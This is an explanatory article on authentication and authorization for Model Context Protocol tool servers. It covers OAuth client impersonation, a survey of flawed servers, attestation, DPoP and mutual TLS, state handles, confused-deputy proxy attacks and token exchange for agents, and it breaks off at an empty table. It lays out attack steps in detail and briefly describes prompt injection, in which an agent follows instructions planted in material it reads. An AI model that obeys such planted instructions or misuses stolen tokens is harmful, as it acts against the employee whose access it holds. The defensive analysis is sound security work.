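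Impersonating Larch can give a malicious program access that it wouldn't get just by running on the employee's computer. The log viewer may be able to read local files or steal tokens that Larch has stored. But if the employee has never connected Larch to the file store, there is no token to steal, and the log viewer can reach the remote account only by impersonating Larch. The operator's list of approved clients doesn't stop it, and its calls appear in the logs as Larch's.

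### How real servers handle registration

Zhou and colleagues tested how well deployed servers carry out these checks. They started from the 2,428 OAuth servers in their census and looked for those that advertised an address for automatic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. That left 1,118. They then removed:

- 387 duplicates
- 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication
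- 50 whose registration address didn't exist
- 207 on which the connection or the test run failed
- 316 behind strict enterprise access controls
- 7 that sent back a response to the sign-in request without involving a user

The remaining 119 make up about 5% of the OAuth servers.

To test each server, the researchers connected to it with the coding assistant Copilot in the editor VS Code and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for intercepting web requests. They wrote an add-on for Burp Suite that picked out the sign-in messages and matched each request with its callback and token exchange. Many servers also sign in to another company's service on the user's behalf, so the add-on had to keep the two sign-ins apart.

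It then looked for nine types of flaw. Passive checks used only the recorded traffic, while active checks sent altered requests, such as one with an invented client ID, to see whether the server accepted them. The researchers had to look at the consent page themselves to check for one of the flaws.

| Flaw | How they tested for it | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | active | 114 |
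| The authorization server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | active | 12 |
| The sign-in to the outside service lacks the one-time-secret check that the client's own sign-in has | passive | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a return address hidden inside the sign-in to the outside service | active | 7 |
| A client can omit the one-time secret, or send it without hashing | passive and active | 81 |
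| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | by eye | 72 |
| The authorization server accepts redirect addresses that don't match the registered one | active | 28 |
| The value that ties a response to its request is missing or predictable | passive | 3 |
| A code works more than once | active | 6 |

The first two rows list the registration flaws, and 115 servers (96.6%) had at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues call the flaws in the one-time secret and consent page rows open client environment flaws, because they matter most when the client runs on a machine that its developer doesn't control. These affected 102 servers (85.7%). Flaws in the link to an outside service affected 18 servers, and more ordinary OAuth mistakes affected 34. Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the four categories.

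The add-on raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 325, the total they report. They also found one flaw the add-on had missed. The manual check was necessary because, for unregistered client IDs, the add-on raised 18 false alarms and found 12 real cases. Most of the false alarms occurred because it stopped following redirects after five steps. The counts for the nine types add up to 335 rather than 325, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the findings.

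One of the flawed servers lets AI coding tools query a company's records of application errors. Its registration address was open to everyone, so an attacker could register a client with a redirect address on the attacker's own website, receive a valid client ID and send a victim the resulting sign-in link. If the victim approved, the code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and take over the victim's access. The one-time secret doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker chose it when creating the link.

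Zhou and colleagues also describe a document-editing server that accepted unregistered redirect addresses and let clients omit the one-time secret. They present the two flaws as a combination that leads to account takeover, but the bad redirect check alone would probably have been enough, because an attacker who writes the whole link can include the hash of a secret that the attacker knows. Letting clients omit the secret matters more when an attacker intercepts a code from a sign-in that a genuine client began.

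The researchers reported the flaws with practical impact to the vendors. The study led to nine entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, seven of them for open registration. The researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's, so the results show that servers had exploitable weaknesses but don't show that criminals had used them.

The 96.6% figure comes only from servers that advertised automatic registration, so it can't describe the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't. The researchers also dropped 316 servers because of enterprise controls, and those were probably among the better protected. Automatic registration is supposed to accept unknown clients, so in most cases the test found it working as designed. A server can limit the damage by accepting only certain kinds of redirect address, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but it will then reject some legitimate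 web clients. Automatic registration doesn't explain the whole result, though, because at least 102 of the 119 servers had some other flaw.

 Even if one ignores registration altogether, at least 102 of the 119 servers had some other flaw.

The add-on also detects only the flaws it has rules for, and both the tests and the census came before the July 2026 revision. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to move to metadata documents, and ask for the standard to recommend these over automatic registration. Under the July revision, it does, because clients and authorization servers "should" support metadata documents and only "may" support automatic registration. The move would not by itself stop an attacker from combining someone else's name with the attacker's own redirect address, because the attacker can publish a metadata document with that name on another domain. It would give authorization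 servers a domain to judge, but this helps only if they apply a policy to it. It also wouldn't fix a consent page that hides the redirect address or a server that doesn't require the one-time secret.

### Attesting the software

Genuine copies of Larch need something that the log viewer can't copy. Carleton suggests a signed statement. Larch's developers run a web service that holds a signing key and publish the matching public key. When the user logs in to Larch, the service issues a short-lived statement that this client is Larch. The client passes the statement to the authorization server, which uses the public key to check the signature.

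Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, are developing a more general version at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes OAuth. Their draft ties the statement to one installed copy:

1. The copy of Larch generates a pair of keys and collects evidence about itself, such as a report from the operating system on which software is running.
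2. It sends the public key and the evidence to the developers' service, which the draft calls the *client attester*.
3. The attester examines the evidence and confirms that the copy holds the private key. It then signs a statement containing Larch's client ID, the copy's public key and an expiry date.
4. The copy sends this statement to the authorization server, together with a fresh signature made with its private key.

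Someone who copies only the statement can't use it, because they lack the private key. The program, which holds the key, can present the same proof to a resource server, which in MCP is the tool server. A tool server such as a file store could then check the program itself, rather than relying entirely on the authorization server's checks.

The strength of the attester's statement depends on the evidence behind it, and the draft does not specify what that evidence must contain. The draft also allows a client without a developers' service to act as its own attester, but the statement then shows little more than that the client holds a key. On phones, Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity can supply evidence from the platform. Phones also let an app claim an HTTPS redirect address on its developer's domain, so that the authorization code goes to the right app. According to Parecki,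 desktop systems currently offer neither, and Carleton describes attestation by desktop operating systems as future work.

On a desktop, then, Larch's service may have little to check except the user's login. A login identifies only the user, and the log viewer can ask the employee to log in to Larch as well. Carleton and Parecki concede that an attacker could still relay requests to the genuine signing service. The attack becomes harder, because the log viewer has to imitate Larch's login and not just quote a public address.

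Larch's developers could instead handle the whole sign-in on their own web service, with a redirect address on larch.example. The authorization server could then reliably identify that service. But the service would have the same problem, because it would need to distinguish genuine copies of Larch from other programs that contact it.

The protection also depends on authorization servers requiring it. A metadata document can list several ways for a client to authenticate, including "none". If Larch's document lists "none" so that Larch can connect to simpler servers, an authorization server that accepts "none" from Larch will also accept it from the log viewer. If the document omits "none", Larch can't use any authorization server that can't check its signatures.

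Attestation is a lot of work for small developers. A metadata document is a single static file, and Carleton and Parecki reasonably expect most client developers to have a website where they can put it. An attestation service has to stay online, protect a signing key and check evidence from every platform on which the client runs. In their proposal, Carleton and Parecki decided against adding signed statements to automatic registration, partly because of the extra work of publishing keys and signing, which attestation also requires. Parecki objects that such defences burden every honest developer but remain voluntary.

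Attestation is also difficult for open-source clients because anyone may change the program and build their own copy. Such a copy is legitimate but doesn't match the official release, so the attester must either refuse to vouch for it or vouch for code it has never examined. If the operators of large authorization servers required attestation, they would also have to decide whose attesters to trust, which would favour companies with established products.

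Under the July 2026 revision, authorization servers "may" require attestation. The attestation draft has the working group's consensus but was not yet a finished standard in October 2026. A company that approves three clients for its file store can sensibly require attestation where the platform supports it. A public server meant to work with any client, including newly written ones, would lose many legitimate clients if it required attestation.

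## What a valid access token proves

The file store receives only a string in a header, whatever an authorization server checked before issuing the token. If the string is a valid token, an authorization server that the file store accepts has approved some access for a particular employee and client, but the sender may be someone else.

An ordinary OAuth token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds a copy, much like a cinema ticket. It records the identities of the employee who approved the access and the program that first collected the token. A server that accepts bearer tokens assumes that whoever presents one matches those identities.

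### What the server checks

Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short signed records. Larch's token for the file store might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-2093",
  "client_id": "https://larch.example/oauth/client.json",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1796461200,
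  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

`sub` identifies the employee. The two times count seconds since the start of 1970, so this token lasts for an hour, from 09:00 to 10:00 on 5 December 2026. The file store makes four main checks:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Signature and issuer (`iss`) | a token that the sender invented or altered, or one from an authorization server that the file store doesn't accept |
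| Expiry (`exp`) | a token past its lifetime |
| Audience (`aud`) | a token that the authorization server issued for a different service |
| Scopes (`scope`) | an operation beyond the approved permissions, such as deleting a file |

Some tokens are random strings with no readable content. To check one, the file store has to ask the authorization server about it, a step called *introspection*. This takes longer, but the reply also shows whether the token is still active. A server that reads JWTs by itself may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

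An exact copy of the token passes all four checks, because they examine the token and not its sender.

### A token presented at the wrong server

Suppose Larch also connects to a small translation server that an intruder has taken over. Both servers accept tokens from the company's identity provider.

1. Larch sends the translation server a token, as it must to use the service.
2. The intruder copies the token and sends it to the file store.
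3. The file store finds a genuine signature, an accepted issuer and an expiry time in the future.
4. It then reads `aud`, finds the translation server's address and refuses the request.

Without the last step, the intruder could do whatever the token's scopes allow at the file store. The risk is greater in MCP than in older uses of OAuth. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that OAuth developed around many clients using one authorization server, whereas one MCP host connects to many servers, some of which it discovers while running. Any of these servers could misuse the tokens it receives.

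Audience binding needs support from three programs. The client must name the file store in a `resource` parameter, both when it asks for authorization and when it collects the token. The authorization server must record that audience, but some authorization servers don't support this, according to the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 security rules. The file store must reject any token that it can't confirm was meant for it. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the operator therefore needs another way to confirm the audience.

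A related rule forbids *token passthrough*. If the file store keeps its documents with a cloud storage company, it must not forward Larch's token there, and needs a separate token from the company's authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's security best practices warn that forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits and leave the wrong identity in the company's logs. If the file store also forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can steal data through it.

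Audience binding limits a stolen token to one server. It doesn't help the server for which the token was issued.

### PKCE protects the step before the token

In Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), the client generates a random secret for each sign-in. The secret protects only the authorization code, which another program on the employee's machine might intercept.

MCP clients must use PKCE and must refuse to continue if the authorization server's published description doesn't list support for it. They must also send the PKCE secret as a SHA-256 hash when they can. An older OAuth option sends it unhashed, which lets anyone who sees the sign-in request read it. The authorization server also has to enforce all this, and most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested did not fully do so.

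PKCE plays no part after the client has the token. The token doesn't contain the secret, and the client never sends the secret to the file store. Someone who steals the token doesn't need the code or the secret to use it.

### A token copied from a log

Suppose a developer at the file store turns on detailed logging to find a fault and forgets that it records every header. At 09:05 the log saves Larch's `Authorization` header. At 09:20 a contractor who can read the logs copies the token and uses it to search the employee's files from a laptop at home.

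The token has a genuine signature and an accepted issuer, and it won't expire for another 40 minutes. Its audience is the file store and its scope covers searching. The contractor also writes "Larch" in `clientInfo`. The file store runs the search and records it as the employee's, made through Larch. The network address may look unusual, but that is weak evidence because people work from home and use mobile connections.

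The specification warns that attackers with stolen tokens can make requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers". An attacker need not get the token from a log at the tool server. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) also lists malicious browser extensions and proxies that decrypt traffic among the places where tokens leak.

MCP's defence is to make leaks rarer and limit how long a leaked token works. Clients and servers must store tokens securely, and authorization servers "should" issue short-lived ones, though the rule sets no maximum lifetime. The contractor's copy stops working at 10:00. Getting a new token requires a refresh token, which Larch sends only to the authorization server, so the file store's log doesn't contain one.

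A thief who copies Larch's own storage may get both. The authorization server must replace a public client's refresh token at each use, so it can detect the theft if the thief and Larch both try to use the same one, and can then cancel the grant. But that may not happen for hours, and a script could copy many files in that time.

### Tying the token to a key

A *sender-constrained token* works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular private key. One way to make such tokens is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specified for the Internet Engineering Task Force. With DPoP, the sign-in would change as follows:

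1. Larch generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, ideally in storage that doesn't allow export.
2. When Larch redeems its authorization code, it adds a header containing a *DPoP proof*, a small JWT that includes the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the access token, in a field called `cnf.jkt`. Its reply gives the token's type as `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`.
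4. For every request to the file store, Larch signs a new proof and sends it alongside the token.

The search for invoice 4417 would then start with these headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Authorization: DPoP (access token)
DPoP: (proof)
```

The main part of the proof would contain five fields:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1796461500,
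  "jti": "q7Zr0kV3mXw81LdA",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

| Field | Content | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` | HTTP method | using the proof with a different method |
| `htu` | address of the request, without any query | using the proof at another server |
| `iat` | time of creation | using the proof long afterwards |
| `jti` | unique identifier | using the proof twice, if the server remembers identifiers |
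| `ath` | SHA-256 hash of the access token | using the proof with another token |

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the server. The request must have only one DPoP header, containing one well-formed JWT of the right type, with all the required fields, an acceptable signature algorithm and no private key. The server then verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, and checks that the proof is recent and that its method and address match the request. Finally, it checks that the hash of the access token matches `ath` and that the public key in the proof matches `cnf.jkt` in the token.

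That last comparison stops the contractor. He or she can generate a new key pair and sign a proof correctly, but the new public key won't match the hash in Larch's token. Reusing Larch's old proof from the log doesn't work either, because servers should accept a proof for only seconds or minutes.

Someone who can read the log as it is written might still reuse a proof before it expires. The file store can prevent this by keeping each `jti` until then. Fett and colleagues note that this is hard when several servers behind one address share no memory. The July 2026 revision of MCP was meant to make that arrangement possible, so an operator who wants strict single use has to bring back some of the shared storage that the revision made unnecessary.

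Proofs made in advance are another problem. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on an office computer, then uses them at home without the key. The bank's server can verify only that the sender has a proof. To prevent this, the server can issue an unpredictable value, called a *nonce*, which the client must include in its proofs. The client may then have to send its first request twice, but the server can include later nonces in its normal replies. Even without nonces, `ath` limits advance proofs to the life of the current token, because nobody can hash a token that doesn't exist yet.

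DPoP would also have stopped the intruder at the translation server, who didn't have Larch's key. Fett and colleagues consider it more robust than audience binding, which they say has been "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. MCP requires audience binding anyway. Audience binding can protect people whose clients don't support DPoP, and the two methods work well together.

DPoP stops a thief from using a stolen access token only if the tool server checks proofs. A server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, which makes gradual upgrades easier but lets a thief use the token too. A server that supports both bearer and DPoP tokens must refuse a DPoP token sent without a proof. An authorization server can also bind a public client's refresh tokens but not its access tokens. This requires no change at the tool server and stops a thief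 from using a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens.

DPoP doesn't identify the program, though. The log viewer that posed as Larch could generate its own keys, sign in under Larch's client ID and receive a token tied to those keys. Its later proofs would all be valid, giving the file store good evidence that the sender held the same key as the program that signed in, but that program would be the log viewer.

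### Mutual TLS

In TLS, the encryption beneath HTTPS, usually only the server presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents one and proves, as the connection opens, that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server can put a hash of the client's certificate in the access token. The tool server then checks that hash against the certificate on the connection, so a token copied from a log fails here too.

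Fett and colleagues acknowledge that TLS-based methods can protect more strongly against altered and repeated messages, because the proof of the key is tied to the connection that carries the message. *DPoP sender-constrained access tokens*, documentation from the authorization software vendor Connect2id, recommends that clients with their own credentials generally consider mutual TLS, and presents DPoP as mainly for public clients. This advice would favour mutual TLS for a client on a company's own servers and DPoP for a desktop program like Larch.

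The choice also depends on the network. If a load balancer decrypts traffic before it reaches the tool server, the tool server doesn't receive the client's certificate and has to rely on the load balancer to check or report it. A DPoP proof is an ordinary header, so it can reach the tool server unless something removes it on the way. *EPOP* (2026), an early draft, proposes combining the token and the proof in a single envelope that would also work outside HTTP.

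| | Bearer token | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the client proves it has the key | never | on each request | when it opens a connection |
| Use of a token copied from a log | works until expiry | fails without the key | fails without the key |
| Use by an attacker who controls the host | works | works | works |

### A compromised host still has the key

If malicious code takes over Larch, it can use Larch's keys. Storage that blocks export stops the attacker from copying the private key, but Larch must be able to sign with it, so code running inside Larch can too. Fett and colleagues explain that the attacker can create new proofs while the client is online and send them from another device. Mutual TLS has the same weakness, since the attacker can send requests over Larch's connections. Neither method helps if a malicious document misleads the model, because Larch will sign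 the resulting call like any other.

A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of a request. This matters in MCP because every tool call is a POST to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proof for a harmless search therefore has the same `htm` and `htu` as the proof for deleting a folder. Anyone who can intercept the request after decryption can replace the search with a deletion without changing the proof. The `Mcp-Name` header doesn't prevent this, because the proof doesn't cover it either. If the token's scopes allow deletion, the file store will accept the request. Fett and colleagues left the body out deliberately to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect it in transit. They allow developers to add other signed fields, but the client and server would have to agree on what those fields mean.

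### Support in MCP

The July 2026 security rules don't mention DPoP or mutual TLS. The Model Context Protocol listed two official authorization extensions in August, and neither adds DPoP. One lets programs sign in without a user, and the other lets a company's identity provider control access.

DPoP is progressing slowly. In their March roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers listed a DPoP proposal as under review but outside their main priorities. By the next roadmap, in August (Model Context Protocol, 2026), finishing DPoP and encouraging its adoption had become a priority. The roadmap page of 16 November still described the specification as unfinished and its working group as "forming". In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index contained no accepted or final proposal for DPoP.

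The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers' review period closes in mid-January, so there is little time to add DPoP to the core text. DPoP could instead become an extension, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* page, extensions are always off by default and the official SDKs don't have to include them.

Developers have begun to add DPoP themselves. In February 2026 the contributor nypdmax (2026) proposed adding optional support to the official Python SDK. The company Frontegg publishes a package that replaces the TypeScript SDK's HTTP transport with one that sends DPoP proofs. Spring, a general Java framework, supports DPoP-bound tokens on the server side, as its *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains. A company that controls its own clients, authorization server and tool servers could therefore use DPoP now, but a public server that required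 it would reject clients that send only bearer tokens.

Mutual TLS has no comparable place on the roadmap. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026), a plan for companies to test their MCP products together before a conference on 7–9 December, covers mutual TLS only as a way for a client to authenticate to the authorization server. The tests don't check whether a tool server ties the resulting token to the client's certificate, and a product can pass using a client secret instead. The test tables don't include DPoP. A product whose vendor claims mutual TLS support for MCP may therefore still accept a stolen access token.

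### Session IDs and state handles are not credentials

A developer can also turn a session ID into a bearer credential by accident. If a server for revision 2025-11-25 checks the access token only during the opening handshake and afterwards accepts the session ID alone, anyone who copies the ID from a log can take over the session without a token, an attack called *session hijacking*.

A server can't prevent session hijacking just by checking that each request has a valid token. An attacker with an account on the same server can send their own valid token with someone else's session ID, so the server must also check that the session belongs to the user the token identifies.

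Session IDs were poor evidence of identity. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reports that hosts used sessions in very different ways. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open from launch until the user closed the program. Alexander's main reasons for removing sessions were practical, such as letting clients reuse lists of tools. The removal also stops servers from mistaking a session ID for evidence of identity, but only if they have moved to the new revision. According to the API company Zuplo, version 2 of the official TypeScript SDK still uses the 2025-11-25 revision by default, so many servers will probably have to handle session IDs for some time.

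*State handles*, the identifiers that replaced sessions for work spanning several calls, carry the same risk. For example, a tool in the file store might gather the employee's documents into an export and return the handle `exp_7f3a` for downloading it. If the file store looks up exports by handle alone, another customer who learns the handle can download those documents with their own valid token.

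Handles are easier to leak than session IDs, which stayed in HTTP headers. Alexander expects them to turn up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to other agents. Their exposure is partly deliberate, because a saved conversation then contains what the model needs to resume its work.

The July 2026 guidance says servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. They "should" store each item under both the handle and the user's ID, take that ID from the verified token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. The ID must not come from an argument in the request, since the sender could put any ID there. A file store that accepts tokens from several authorization servers should also include the issuer in the key, because two of those servers might use the same ID for different people.

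This rule conflicts with one advantage Alexander claims for handles, that a user can give one to a colleague. If the file store refuses everyone except the original user, the colleague gets an error. Alexander's comparison with Google Docs suggests a better arrangement. A document's address contains its ID, but Google checks a list of permitted people before opening the document. The file store could keep a similar list for each export and still check every caller's token.

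A server without authentication can't do any of this, so its handles are bearer tokens. Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime, and suggests that UUIDv4, a common type of random identifier, qualifies. UUIDv4 has only 122 random bits, but that is still too many to guess. Randomness doesn't protect against copying, so anyone who finds the handle in a chat log can use it until it expires.

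## Which user and which agent stand behind a request

A file store that checks every token correctly may still be unable to identify who chose to make a call. Suppose a company runs Heron, an AI platform with 200 agents, on its own servers. One agent matches invoices to payments, another drafts reports, and employees can ask any of them for help. The file store receives a request from Heron to delete last year's invoices. An employee approved Heron's access months ago, the company runs Heron, the client inside Heron holds the token, and one of the 200 agents chose the deletion.

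If the token is valid, `sub` identifies the employee and `client_id` identifies Heron. MCP has no standard field for the company, but the file store can often infer it, for example when the company's own authorization server issued the token. The agent doesn't appear anywhere. Tigera makes this point about the July 2026 revision with an example in which 200 agents behind one host share one client identity.

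| What differs between two requests | What differs in the token |
|---|---|
| the employee | `sub` |
| the host program | `client_id`, unless one program is impersonating the other |
| the agent, with the same employee and host | nothing |
| whether the employee or a malicious document prompted the call | nothing |

Heron could put the agent's name in `clientInfo`, but the file store couldn't verify it. Heron could also register each agent as a separate client. This works for a handful of permanent agents, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) describes agents as short-lived, self-updating and acting for many users at once. Administrators would soon have a long list of registrations for agents that no longer exist. Separate IDs also add little protection if Heron holds all 200 sets of credentials, because a fault in Heron could attach the wrong set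 to a request.

Even `sub` doesn't always identify a person. MCP allows clients to act on their own behalf, perhaps for a nightly job, and then no user stands behind the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that `sub` routinely holds the IDs of people, service accounts, agents and other programs, with no standard way to tell them apart. A server that assumes every `sub` is a person may attribute the nightly job to an employee.

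### The confused deputy

When someone without authority gets a program to use its authority for them, the program is a *confused deputy*. Dumbris, in *The Confused Deputy Problem in MCP Authentication*, traces the idea to Norm Hardy in 1988. The file store could become a confused deputy because it keeps its documents with a cloud storage company. If its storage credential opens every document, and it fetches whatever a caller requests without checking the caller's rights, an intern can ask for the payroll and get it. The storage company sees only a valid request from the file store.

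An agent can be a confused deputy too. In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them using the employee's access. Identifying the agent doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the genuine agent.

MCP's rules on confused deputies deal mainly with *proxy servers*, which offer tools for another company's service. Take a proxy that connects AI applications to an outside calendar service. Larch signs in to the proxy, and the proxy signs in to the calendar service on the employee's behalf. The calendar service may not support automatic registration, so the proxy registers there once and uses the same client ID for everybody. The Model Context Protocol's security best practices describe an attack on this arrangement:

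1. The employee connects Larch to the proxy. The proxy sends the employee's browser to the calendar service, where the employee approves access for the proxy.
2. The calendar service stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
4. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
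5. The employee clicks the link, and the proxy sends the browser to the calendar service under the same client ID as before.
6. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and returns the browser to the proxy.
7. The proxy issues an authorization code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's website.
8. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the employee's calendar through the proxy.

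The calendar service recognized a client that the employee had approved. Many programs shared that client's ID, so the service couldn't tell them apart, just as the file store can't tell Heron's agents apart. The proxy could distinguish the attacker's client from Larch, but it didn't ask the employee about the new client.

The proxy must therefore obtain consent for each client before it starts the outside sign-in. It must keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check that list every time. If it stores approvals in a cookie, the cookie must apply to only one client ID. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants at the outside service and the redirect address. The attacker can register under the name "Larch", so the redirect address is a better guide to the client's identity than the name is. Zhou and colleagues found that many real consent pages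 left out the redirect address.

The proxy sends a random value, called `state`, with the outside sign-in and checks that the same value comes back. It must not store that value in the browser until the employee has approved the client. Otherwise an attacker could craft a link that skips the proxy's consent page, and the proxy would still accept the response.

The core specification requires this consent only for dynamically registered clients. A proxy that accepted any client's metadata document without asking the user would probably be just as exposed, because an attacker can also publish a metadata document.

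### Why a server may not forward its caller's token

The proxy's developer might try to avoid the double sign-in by having Larch obtain a token directly from the calendar service and having the proxy forward it with each request. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules forbid this practice, known as token passthrough.

Passthrough can make the calendar service's logs misleading. It also makes it hard for the proxy to tell its clients apart, because the calendar service issued the token and the proxy may be unable to read it. If the developer later wants the proxy to limit certain clients, they will have to add separate tokens anyway.

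The ban leaves the proxy with two main options. It can hold a separate calendar token for each employee, which lets the calendar service identify the employee and the proxy but not Larch or any agent. Or it can use one powerful account for everybody, in which case the calendar service can identify only the proxy, and the proxy has to check each caller's rights itself or become a confused deputy. Under either option, the calendar service gets less information about the original caller than the proxy has, so the proxy needs some way to pass on the missing details.

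### Recording who acts for whom

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the Internet standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program give an authorization server one token and receive another for use at the next service. In *impersonation*, the new token identifies only the user, so the next service can't distinguish the program from the user. In *delegation*, the new token identifies both the user and the program.

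Suppose an employee asks Heron's planning agent to sort out some unpaid bills, and the planning agent hands the job to the invoice agent. To reach the file store, the invoice agent sends the authorization server a *subject token* for the employee and an *actor token* for itself. The authorization server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can help by listing permitted actors in a field called `may_act`. The new token might then include these fields:

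```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-2093",
  "client_id": "https://heron.example.com/client.json",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. The authorization server signs this record. The file store can check the signature, but not how the authorization server established that the invoice agent was really involved.

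The record of earlier agents is weaker evidence. Jones lets servers consider the current actor in access decisions but treats earlier actors as information only. McGuinness explains that an authorization server may copy earlier names into a new token without authenticating those agents itself. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the whole chain. Their draft defines six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it.

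A chain can also make access harder to revoke. A token exchange doesn't closely link the new token to the original, so if the employee revokes the original, the invoice agent's token may keep working until it expires.

McGuinness's own draft, from April 2026, would make the `act` field more uniform. Each actor would have an issuer as well as a name, because two companies might both have an "invoice-agent". The token should also include the actor's type, such as AI agent. Servers would ideally check whether this agent may act for this user. The draft leaves that decision to local policy, so companies that exchange tokens still have to agree on which agents may act for whom.

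The employee in this example never approved the invoice agent by name. WorkOS describes a draft in which the client names the agent when it asks for authorization, and the user consents to that agent. The authorization server then issues an access token identifying the user, client and agent only if the agent's own token matches the name the user approved.

The standards behind MCP's core authorization rules don't include token exchange, but companies can add it. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* describes a design Uber published in May 2026, in which an on-call agent calls an investigation agent, which calls a gateway to MCP servers. At each hop, a token exchange narrows the permissions and records who is acting for whom. Uber customized the token exchange standard for its own auditing, which is easier for a company that controls every hop.

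### Access through a company's identity provider

The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page describes an official extension that uses token exchange for a different purpose. It lets a company decide centrally which tool servers its employees can reach:

1. The employee logs in to the host with a company account.
2. The host asks the company's identity provider for permission to reach a particular tool server.
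3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a short-lived statement called an *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (ID-JAG).
4. The host presents the ID-JAG to the tool server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) requires the statement to identify the employee, the client and the authorization server that will receive it. The statement can also identify the company's account at the identity provider, which helps when one provider serves many companies.

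The identity provider identifies the employee and the client in a signed statement, the ID-JAG. The tool server never receives this statement and can't check it, so its authorization server does. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* guide for the official Python SDK lists the necessary checks, including the signature, the intended recipient, whether the client presenting the statement is the one it identifies, and whether the statement has been used before. The tool server then checks the resulting access token as it would any other.

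The extension by itself does almost nothing to establish which agent is behind a request. An ID-JAG may include an `act` field, but Parecki and colleagues define no rules for validating an actor token. They warn that a client could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token, overstating that agent's authority. They also state that the client's identity is no substitute for the agent's.

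The extension also removes the consent page that employees would otherwise see for each server, because an administrator has already set the policy. A valid token therefore shows that the company allowed this employee to use the server through this client, but the employee may not know about the connection.

When an employee's access is withdrawn, the identity provider can refuse to issue another ID-JAG, but an access token already in use may work until it expires. The extension page's claim that withdrawal takes effect immediately across all clients is therefore too strong unless the authorization server also cancels existing tokens. The example token lasts five minutes in the Python guide and a day in the draft by Parecki and colleagues.

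According to WorkOS, the extension became stable in June 2026, and Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Claude and the editor VS Code also support it, and the launch announcement listed Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others as accepting it. Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for clients that can keep a credential secret, so it suits Heron better than a desktop program like Larch.

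### Identities for the agents themselves

Token exchange can identify an agent only if another system can confirm the agent's identity. A *workload identity* is a credential that a computing platform gives to a program it runs. SPIFFE, an open standard for such credentials, lets the platform issue the invoice agent a short-lived signed identity. The platform selects that identity using information it has about the running program, so the agent doesn't choose its own name.

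Tigera recommends this approach and sells a product based on it. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft framework, also uses SPIFFE to authenticate agents and relies on a separate draft for recording delegation between them. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each agent to have its own short-lived identity, tied to claims that others can verify.

With a workload identity, the platform's operator vouches for the agent. If the file store receives the credential and trusts the platform's signing keys, it can check the credential itself, but MCP has no standard field for sending it. The agent can instead give the credential to the authorization server as its actor token. The authorization server then checks it and records the result in `act`, so the file store again relies on the authorization server.

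A platform can confirm an agent's identity only if it can tell that agent apart from the others. If Heron runs all 200 agents inside one program, they appear to the platform as one workload, and Heron decides which agent is which. Running each agent in its own isolated process would let the platform distinguish them, but it would require more computing resources and administration. Even then, the credential would identify the process but would not show why the model made a call.

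| Method | Who vouches for the agent | What the tool server can check itself |
|---|---|---|
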